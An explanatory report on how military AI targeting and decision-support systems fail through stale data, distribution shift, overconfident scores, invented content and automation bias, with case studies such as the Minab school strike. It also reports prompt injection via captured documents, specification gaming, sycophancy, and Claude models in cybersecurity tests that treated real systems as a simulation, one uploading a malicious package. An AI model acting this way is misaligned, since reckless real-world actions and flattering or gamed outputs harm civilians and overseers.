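# How military AI decision systems fail by accident or fall under hostile control

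## How AI enters a military decision

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to turn military data into assessments, target nominations or recommended actions for a human who decides. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence, find and rank targets, compare plans and warn of attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software back to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate, hand-built decision trees. Developers now use machine learning, training a model on large volumes of data so that it picks up patterns nobody wrote down.

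The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets, once someone has activated it, with no further action by an operator. A decision-support system, by contrast, produces a screen display or a document, and a person has to act before anything happens. That human step is a real safeguard, but its strength depends on what information reaches the person and how it got there.

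### One decision in five steps

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes an imagined targeting case that is a useful guide to how AI enters a military decision. It begins when intelligence analysts ask the software to identify and prioritise targets in their area.

The first step uses sensors and databases to gather information. In the memo's case, the new recordings are intercepted communications between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles at one site, and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. Databases supply material stored earlier, such as maps, older target files and lists of protected sites. The later steps draw on both the recordings and the stored material, which becomes outdated.

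The second step, fusion, combines recordings and files into a single account of who is where. Models first convert each feed into a comparable form. For example, a vision model marks vehicles in an image, and a language model extracts names and places from an intercept. Other software then matches these fragments by place and time, so that a picture of covered trucks, a phone call and a social media post from the next village become one entry. Wood and colleagues describe a commercial example, MetaConstellation, from the US data company Palantir. It draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-identification signals and social media. According to Palantir, it also alerts users when conditions they have set are met and answers questions in plain English. Matching can go wrong even when every fragment is accurate. If the phone call came from a different convoy, the merged entry is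 false but looks better supported than any of its parts.

The software produces a ranked list of targets from the fused account. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm, which in the memo's case accounts for nearby civilian infrastructure. The confidence level is a number or band that shows how strongly the system's data fit the pattern of a target. If developers have calibrated it well, about nine in ten entries marked 90 percent will be correct, as long as conditions resemble those of the tests. The confidence level does not measure whether a file is current or genuine. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes NATO members applying different confidence thresholds and operational rules, so allies may interpret the same data differently.

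A targeting analyst now picks an entry and asks for strike options. The software takes in the target, the available aircraft and munitions, and the limits on their use, and returns pairings of platform and munition optimised to keep the risk to civilians and friendly forces low. Then new intelligence indicates that the target is preparing to move, and the analyst asks for options that use only what is already on station. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, which changes the harm estimate. The blast radius can be predicted from physics, but the target's departure is a guess about what people will do. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, says that accurate models and directly observed data are lacking for predictions of human behaviour.

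Approval is the last step. The revised option and its estimate go to an officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer, who weigh the chance of the target escaping against the added danger to civilians. They issue an order, refuse, or ask for another look. They hold all the formal authority, but in practice they choose among what four earlier steps have left them. They do not see the site that ranked two-hundredth, or the intercept that was dropped because it matched nothing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", and their own example supports this. The example is also a best case, because the software flags the larger blast radius in time for someone to consider it, and a fielded system is not guaranteed to do the same.

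### Classifiers, language models and agents

The word "AI" covers quite different systems along this chain. Wood and colleagues want people to name the particular system they mean, because a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. They are right, at least when the question is how systems fail.

An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a label with a score, such as "tank, 0.94". It can label a bus as a missile launcher or miss a real launcher, but it doesn't generate an explanation to support the mistake. It is most likely to fail under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in the training data, for example because of snow, an odd camera angle, or a vehicle type missing from the training images. Because the task is fixed, testers can at least count the errors.

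A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, takes in text and generates more text, a fragment at a time. It can condense a hundred intercepts into a page, but it can also include a meeting that never took place. CSET warns that these models can mislead users with confident errors and fabricated justifications, and can make people more willing to accept a bad recommendation. A classifier, by contrast, gives no argument for its mistakes. Language models also receive the user's orders and the material they read in the same form, as text, so a model can treat a sentence in a captured document as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection.

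An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It searches databases, calls other programs, reads the results and chooses the next step. Agents do the fusing in the memo's case. The US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, has a project called Agent Network for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. An agent's mistakes compound over a task. If a task takes ten steps and the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the whole task correctly only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), assuming the errors are independent and nothing catches them. An agent with permission to edit records can also leave errors in data that other people rely on.

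### The systems in use in 2026

Most fielded systems combine these types. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, grew out of a project that did only a classifier's job, detecting objects in video. Kreps notes that the project went from training algorithms to live operations in under a year. Maven now covers most of the chain, from merging intelligence to targeting. Anthropic's language model Claude reportedly ran inside it during the war on Iran that began in February 2026. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, though "helped orchestrate" could mean anything from summarising reports to nominating targets. After Anthropic refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon brought in other suppliers, including OpenAI, and it has disclosed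 that Elon Musk's Grok also works within Maven. Operators may therefore be working with a model that is new to them, even though the display looks the same.

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a broader system. The Army wants it to replace separate programs for artillery, intelligence, supply and other functions with shared data and a common set of applications, so that a division's staff all work from the same information. NGC2 supplies the data infrastructure for the five-step chain as well as recommendations, so the security flaws that Army reviewers found in an early prototype mattered beyond any one application.

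GenAI.mil is closer to an office tool. The Pentagon opened the portal in December 2025 to let military and civilian staff draft, summarise and research with commercial language models, initially Google's Gemini. It is not a targeting system, but it can still affect a targeting decision if an analyst pastes its summary into a file that someone else later treats as intelligence.

Israel has used two systems in Gaza that recommend targets: the Gospel, for buildings and other structures, and Lavender, for people. Public reporting does not establish what data the Gospel uses, though Kreps cites experts who suggest drone feeds, intercepted communications, surveillance and patterns of behaviour. Ukraine's Delta, which began under NATO sponsorship, merges drone, satellite and sensor data for commanders and now also recognizes targets automatically. Its developers update the live system within days,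 while units are using it in combat. China's armed forces are pursuing what they term "intelligentized" warfare, with AI in every branch, but public detail on fielded decision-support systems is scarce, so comparisons with Maven or Delta are mostly guesswork.

### Accident and capture

Any of these systems can cause harm through accidental failure or capture. An accidental failure is a harmful output or effect that nobody intended and no adversary caused. Capture means a hostile or unauthorised party gains control over what the system outputs, through its inputs, training, software or operators. This control may last months, as when an intruder remains in the software, or a few seconds, as when a decoy tank draws a missile.

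Directive 3000.09 does not separate accidents from hostile action. Its glossary counts coding errors, malfunctions and human mistakes as "failure", along with enemy cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys. This grouping is reasonable for a weapon designer, since the missile lands in the wrong place either way. But it hides whether the cause was an accident or an attack, which is what someone trying to prevent a recurrence most needs to know.

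A target list might identify a walled compound at the edge of a town as a barracks, with high confidence, based on satellite imagery, a database record and two intercepts. The label could be wrong by accident if soldiers lived there until three years ago, when a clinic moved in and nobody updated the record. Press reports blame this kind of failure for the US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The label could also be wrong through capture, if the compound was always a clinic and someone with access to the database entered a false record and sent fake radio messages to be intercepted. The analyst would see the same entry in both cases, and the imagery would not reveal the error, because walls, a gate and parked vehicles fit a clinic as well as a barracks.

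The screen does not show who wrote the record, when, from which account, or what else that account accessed, and this is the evidence that would distinguish the old file from the planted one. Kreps proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation carry timestamps, model versions, thresholds and supporting evidence, so that investigators can reconstruct it. This would probably expose the old file by its date. It would help less with the planted one, because an intruder who can write a false record may also be able to write a false date.

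The right response also depends on whether the record is stale or planted. If it is stale, the analyst should recheck the site and other records of the same age. If it was planted, an opponent chose the place and time, so the analyst has to doubt everything that came through the same channel, including any recheck that relies on it.

An AI system can fail by accident even when its data is accurate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a system that ranks minor targets above important ones because its training inadvertently rewarded it for easy confirmations.

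### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The main US policy on autonomy and lethal force, Directive 3000.09, sets requirements for weapons. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems must be tested realistically, including against opponents who adapt, and designed to resist tampering. Most new autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

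The directive excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that this exempts software which only analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action, and the text supports them. The distinction is odd, because a semi-autonomous weapon, as the directive defines it, may itself cue potential targets to an operator and prioritise the ones selected. The testing rules cover that function when it is built into an armed drone, but apparently not when it runs in a separate program at headquarters that feeds a hundred drones. The boundary is also unclear, because the directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the department's dictionary, and a lawyer might argue that software serving one weapon closely enough is part of that weapon.

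Other rules also apply to decision-support software. The law of war and the rules of engagement bind whoever orders the strike, and a Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for any AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command. In 2020 the department also adopted five ethical principles for AI, which call for well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life, among other things. NATO's comparable principles for AI in defence call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. These commitments are broad, but they lack the directive's approval requirement. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's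 guidelines.

The gap may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. In mid-August the Department of War's official register, *DoW Issuances*, still listed the January 2023 version. No newer version has been confirmed, so the exclusion applies under the last version known to be in force but may not apply under its successor.

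The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's review process into law, require records of target-selection data and logic, and set up a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS reported that the draft would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That clause would cover software that only makes recommendations, but the draft does not define that judgment. As of NOTUS's report in June, the bill had not reached the Senate floor.

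## Errors that arise without an enemy

An accidental failure may come from an outdated record, terrain missing from the training data, a score that overstates the odds, a sentence a language model made up, or a training objective that rewarded the wrong behaviour. Fixing one of these problems usually does little for the others.

### Stale and mislabelled data

An outdated entry, such as one that still lists a clinic as the barracks it used to be, can mislead software as easily as it can mislead an analyst. A program will treat the label as current unless its designers made it weigh the age of the entry. Consulting more programs doesn't help if they all read the same record, because they will all make the same mistake.

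Mislabelled data is wrong from the start. If the people who tag training images mark fire engines as missile trucks, the model learns to repeat the mistake. If the same people tagged the test images, the test counts the mistake as a correct answer, and measured accuracy stays high until someone checks the labels against the original scenes or hires a second team to tag the images again.

### The school in Minab

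On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Egypt Independent. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building was inside the military compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

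A preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March, although President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame. Officers at US Central Command, which was striking the adjacent base, had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the target coordinates.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account of how the data stayed out of date. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged it in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry, which relied on seven-year-old imagery. The central database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated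 replacement is years behind schedule. Congress's audit office flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

Three sources told CNN that, for "expediency", officials also ignored repeated calls to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This is consistent with the loss of the analyst's note, since an alert that a file is old prompts an officer to look again but doesn't show that the place has changed, as the note would have. US doctrine also has an optional vetting step that checks the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone started it.

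The role of AI is much less certain. In September Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats that list, but its headline goes well beyond it. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely worked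 as programmed.

All of these statements could be true together. If Maven recommended the site because its record listed it as a "naval facility", a planner with a printed list could have made the same mistake. The software would then have contributed by moving a bad entry toward a strike faster than people could check it, which is plausible on a day with more than 1,000 targets. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing tasks. But no public account establishes what Maven displayed for this site or how long anyone spent on it. The public evidence supports a failure of record-keeping and checking, but not the claim that a model misidentified the school as a base from imagery.

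The Pentagon had not published its findings as of 26 November. Investigators sent them to Central Command in April, and an official explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and needed further examination, Egypt Independent reports. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect no release before 3 November, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026).

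### Distribution shift

A model can also fail when every record is current. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it makes few errors on the training images, but it doesn't control how the model handles images unlike them. If most missile launchers in the training photographs stood on pale sand, the model may learn to associate sand with launchers. It could then miss a launcher in snow or mistake a water tanker in the desert for a launcher.

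Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. The first generation of models did worse, with detection accuracy under 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions and at times under 10%, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, so they don't show how well the 2026 version performs. A single average would have hidden the drop to below 30% from a commander operating in fog.

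Conditions can shift without any change in how things look. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary trucks. In a training set where half the vehicles are launchers, about 95% of its alarms are correct:

0.90 × 0.50 / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50) ≈ 0.95

The army then points it at a motorway where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher. The images are just as clear and the detector is just as good at its job, but now only about 15% of its alarms are correct:

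0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

If a unit took a detector from a battlefield full of armour to a city, most of the vehicles the detector flagged would be ordinary trucks, even if the developers had tested it honestly.

### Scores that overstate the odds

A model's confidence score is an unreliable defence against unfamiliar conditions because it often doesn't fall when the model encounters them. This is partly because of how classifiers compute the score. The network first gives each label a raw number. A function called softmax then raises the constant e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so that the scores add up to one. With raw numbers of 6 for "launcher", 2 for "bus" and 1 for "tank", "launcher" gets a score of about 0.98.

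That 0.98 is the launcher's score relative to only two alternatives, a bus and a tank. If the object is a mobile crane and the model has no label for cranes, the scores for the three labels must still add up to one. An analyst who reads "98% launcher" as the chance that a launcher is there is overinterpreting the score, because it doesn't account for objects outside those three labels.

Developers can correct scores that are too high, commonly by dividing all the raw numbers by a constant before the last step. Dividing by two would lower the launcher's score from 0.98 to 0.82. Developers choose the constant by comparing scores with results on test images, so in new terrain the corrected score may be as misleading as the old one.

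Fusing several reports into one entry can inflate confidence when one report repeats another. Suppose an analyst gives a site a 10% chance of being a command post, or odds of 1 to 9. A report then arrives that is nine times as likely if the site is a command post as if it is not. It raises the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%. A second independent report of the same strength would raise the chance to 90%, but if the second report repeats the first in other words, the correct figure is still 50%. Software that counts both as independent will show 90%, and the entry will list two sources. Intelligence staff have long known this problem as circular reporting, and automatic fusion can produce it at scale unless the system tracks where each report came from.

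### Invented content from language models

A language model writes in fragments, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text before it. This makes the model good at summaries, since a faithful summary is usually a likely one. But nothing in this process checks whether a claim is true, so where a report has a gap, the model may fill it with whatever such reports usually contain.

Suppose a model is summarising twelve intercepted calls, and static in one of them drowns out the name of the village where a commander plans to stop. Commanders in the other calls often stop at one village, so the model names that village in its summary. The guess is hard to catch because the sentence is fluent and probably fits everything else the analyst knows. If the summary is then filed, the next search will return the guess as a source, in a document with an official heading.

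The way developers grade models can make this worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model scores better by always answering, even when its chance of being right is one in ten. In intelligence work, naming the wrong village can do far more harm than giving no answer, so a grading scheme for military use should subtract points for confident errors.

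Developers can also require each sentence of a summary to link to its source passage. An analyst who clicked the link for the village would find static. This works when people follow the links, but it helps less with omissions, because a warning that the model left out has no link.

### Goals that training specified badly

Some systems err because they have learned to pursue something other than what their developers wanted. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the literal objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that was trained to play a boat-racing game and rewarded for points. It learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly because this scored more than finishing the race. The target-ranking system that Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagined makes the same error when it favours minor targets because they are easy to confirm.

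A headquarters can set such an objective without noticing. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that armed forces deploy targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Central Command had reportedly told Washington that it had mostly exhausted its list of targets in Iran, but the war continued. A model trained to maximize the number of targets struck could have scored very well in this campaign while doing little to achieve the war's purpose.

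Goal misgeneralisation is harder to detect, because the system behaves correctly throughout training. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by training a program to play a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going to the coin.

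A military version might be a planner that learns to keep civilian harm low. If the streets were empty at night in every training scenario, "strike at night" and "strike when few people are about" would earn the same reward, and the developers couldn't tell which rule the system had learned. During Ramadan, when many people go out after sunset, the two rules would lead to opposite choices. Testers would find the flaw only if they built a scenario with crowded streets at night.

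Language models have a related fault, sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear. Developers train these models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. So if a colonel asks for evidence that a convoy is carrying missiles, the model may collect all the supporting evidence and leave out contrary evidence, such as an invoice for cement. Staff can easily test for this by asking the opposite question ("what suggests that this convoy is civilian?") and checking whether the model's assessment changes, which it shouldn't when only the question is different.

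### Somalia, Barisha and the case for precision

Single mistakes can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less harmful overall. That would require comparing many strikes with and without AI. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, attempted something close to this for Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Its study, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November with The Intercept, compares alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven's introduction with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny repeats the study's figures, and dividing deaths by strikes gives the deaths per strike.

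| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 79 deaths. The rise in the share of harmful strikes could easily be due to chance, because the rounded shares correspond to only about nine strikes before and a little over thirty after.

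Policy changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, as The Intercept (2019) reported. Earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the new ones were looser. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Since about nine months of the "before" period fell under the new rules, a fairer test would compare those months with the nine that followed Maven's arrival.

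The study therefore can't show that Maven caused the deaths, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it did. But it is evidence against the claim that AI visibly reduced harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the investigation, reports that Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so they might have expected good results there.

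A correct detection can still lead to harm. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha in Syria. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, and human observers missed a vehicle some 300 metres away. Maven's software detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who says they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

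According to the public account, Maven made no error at Barisha, because it detected a vehicle that was there. Somebody then had to decide whether the people inside were fighters, which couldn't be determined from the detection. With better detection, a commander has to make this judgement about more objects, often with less time for each.

AI could also make strikes more precise. In Barisha, the software detected something that people had overlooked, and the same ability could reveal a family in a courtyard before a missile strikes. In Minab, a program that compared target lists with public maps might have flagged the school for a human to check. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that better-connected systems with more AI would reduce errors of this kind. Software is also well suited to working through the backlog of old files that people have left in the US database.

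There is much less evidence of how AI has affected precision in actual strikes. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection, and a spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the company was describing its own product. CSET's 2024 study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps offers firmer evidence, though only about output per person. The corps reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A small staff can also produce wrong targets quickly. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

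Better evidence would require records that may not exist. A US strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When reporters asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, according to Airwars (2026). If that is right, neither Palantir nor its critics can test their claims against the full record, because nobody can separate the strikes that used AI from those that didn't.

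### Live systems mistaken for an exercise

Sometimes the software identifies every object correctly but misjudges the situation as a whole. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

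A language model learns about its situation only through its input. That input may include both the statement "this is a simulation" and evidence against it, such as the name of a real company on a login page. If the model gives the statement more weight, actions that would be harmless in a practice environment affect real machines. In these incidents, people mistakenly connected the models to real systems, and the models then failed to act on signs that something was wrong. Either fault alone would have done much less damage.

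Nobody has reported an incident like this in a targeting system, so applying the results of cybersecurity tests to war is an inference. It is a small one, because staffs rehearse on the software they fight with, and exercises use invented units and orders and loosened permissions. An agent that still has yesterday's exercise instructions might send a practice fire order to a real battery. A system can also present exercise data as real. In November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no attack.

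Keeping practice systems on a separate network, with no passwords or addresses for real weapons, is a stronger safeguard than telling a model more firmly whether it is in an exercise or a real operation. An agent on that network could not fire a real weapon even if it mistook the exercise for a real operation. The firmer instruction would help only until somebody forgot to update it.

### Independent and shared errors

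The number of errors a system makes is only part of the danger, because errors can arrive singly or all together. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets a day, about the number that US and Israeli forces struck on the first day in Iran. Each nomination has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 a day. The standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around that average, is

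√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

so on about 19 days out of 20 the count will fall between 11 and 29. Twenty wrong targets a day is a terrible number, but it is a steady one, and a headquarters could hire enough reviewers to look for them.

Now suppose that the nominations are otherwise perfect but all depend on one component, such as a map database or the setting that separates exercises from live operations. On any given day that component has a one-in-50 chance of failing, and when it fails it corrupts all 1,000 nominations. On most days there are no errors. The average is still 20 errors a day (1,000 / 50), but the standard deviation is now about 140.

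Ordinary quality checks are much better at catching independent errors than shared ones. Suppose 2% of nominations are wrong overall and a team re-examines 50 random nominations each day. If the errors are independent, the team has about a 64% chance of finding at least one each day (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and within a few weeks it will have a fair estimate of the rate. If a shared fault makes every nomination wrong on one day in 50, the team finds nothing on the other 49. A ten-day trial would have an 82% chance of missing the fault altogether (0.98¹⁰), and the system would then go into service with no recorded errors. On the bad day the team would find 50 errors out of 50, which would be a clear warning if the result arrived before the aircraft took off.

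A second reviewer is less useful when both reviewers rely on the same data. If each misses 2% of errors for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same error only 0.04% of the time. But if they use the same faulty database, both will miss the errors it causes, and the second review won't help catch them.

Real systems fall between the two extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two nominations, the standard deviation for n nominations with error rate p becomes

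√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

When ρ is just 0.01, a link too weak to notice in any pair of targets, the spread rises from 4.4 to almost 15. A day with 50 errors would be practically impossible if the errors were independent, but with this weak link it is likely enough to plan for.

The entry for the school in Minab was wrong because the analyst's tool was not linked to the target database. Any other site whose correction remained in that tool would have had the same kind of error, and the public record doesn't show how many there were. A fault in one of Maven's common components could have affected nearly the whole US campaign in Iran, since Maven supported almost all of its 13,500 strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

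## Why human approval lets errors through

Even if a shared fault had corrupted most of Maven's target list, a person would still have had to approve each strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has confirmed that his command uses AI but says that humans make the final decision to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That settles who is responsible. How many wrong nominations those people stop is a separate matter, and it depends on three quantities:

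errors passed = nominations × error rate × (1 − share caught)

In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 nominations made each day (2%) are wrong. If reviewers have enough time to catch 90% of the errors, 2 get through. If they have only a brief look at each nomination and catch 30%, 14 get through, even though the software and the rule requiring human approval are the same.

Long reviews need a lot of staff. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 nominations take 500 hours of work, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. At two minutes each, three people can do it. A commander who is short of staff will be tempted to choose two-minute reviews, and the errors they miss won't be obvious on the day, because a mistaken approval looks like any other.

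Better software can also increase the total number of errors that get through. If developers halve the error rate to 1% and the headquarters responds by tripling its nominations to 3,000, a brief review that misses 70% of errors lets through 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.70 = 21, up from 14. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) rightly treats this growth in scale and speed as a separate issue from AI's effect on people's judgement, because the total can rise even if every reviewer is as careful as before.

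### Errors that reviewers can't see

Reviewers catch some kinds of error more easily than others. If the software labels a water tanker as a missile launcher, a careful analyst can see the mistake in the image. An outdated record is harder to catch because everything on the screen may agree with it.

Suppose half of the 20 errors come from outdated records, and the reviewer's screen relies on the same records. A long review catches none of those 10 errors and 9 of the other 10, so 11 get through instead of 2. A brief review lets 17 through. Even with unlimited time, 10 would still get through, because the reviewer is checking the nomination against the same entry it came from. In Minab, staff reviewed the school building several times without correcting its record.

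To catch this kind of error, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the system, such as a new image, a public map or a call to someone who knows the town. More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to get that evidence.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a clinic the software has labelled a barracks. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. For example, an analyst who sees no "protected site" warning may assume there is no protected site. Omissions are probably harder to notice because there is nothing on the screen to doubt.

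People can rely too much on automation without being lazy. If 98% of nominations are correct, an analyst who reviews 20 a shift and approves them all will be wrong only about once every two and a half shifts. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. So reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. If the error rate fell from 2% to 1% but the share caught fell from 90% to 30%, the number of errors passed per 1,000 nominations would rise from 2 to 7.

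Reviewers who do look at the evidence may still miss errors because of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits a belief one already holds. An analyst who reads the system's label, "barracks, 94%", before opening the image is likely to see the gate as a guard post. If the same analyst had opened the image first, they might have noticed the ambulance beside the gate.

*Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reviews research on how people work with AI and reports that people tend to follow the machine under tight deadlines, while longer deadlines give them room to verify its suggestions. Just Security also warns of de-skilling, the loss of an ability that people no longer practise. An analyst who has spent two years confirming the software's labels has had little practice at identifying vehicles alone, and will need that skill when a label is wrong.

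The way the software presents a decision also matters. Wood and colleagues point to framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes what people choose. An officer might approve a strike with "a 96% chance of no civilian harm" but hesitate over one with "a 4% chance of civilian harm". They also mention action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. If the screen shows three ranked strike options, the officer may spend the available time deciding which is best and never consider whether to strike.

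### Experiments with the public and with cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

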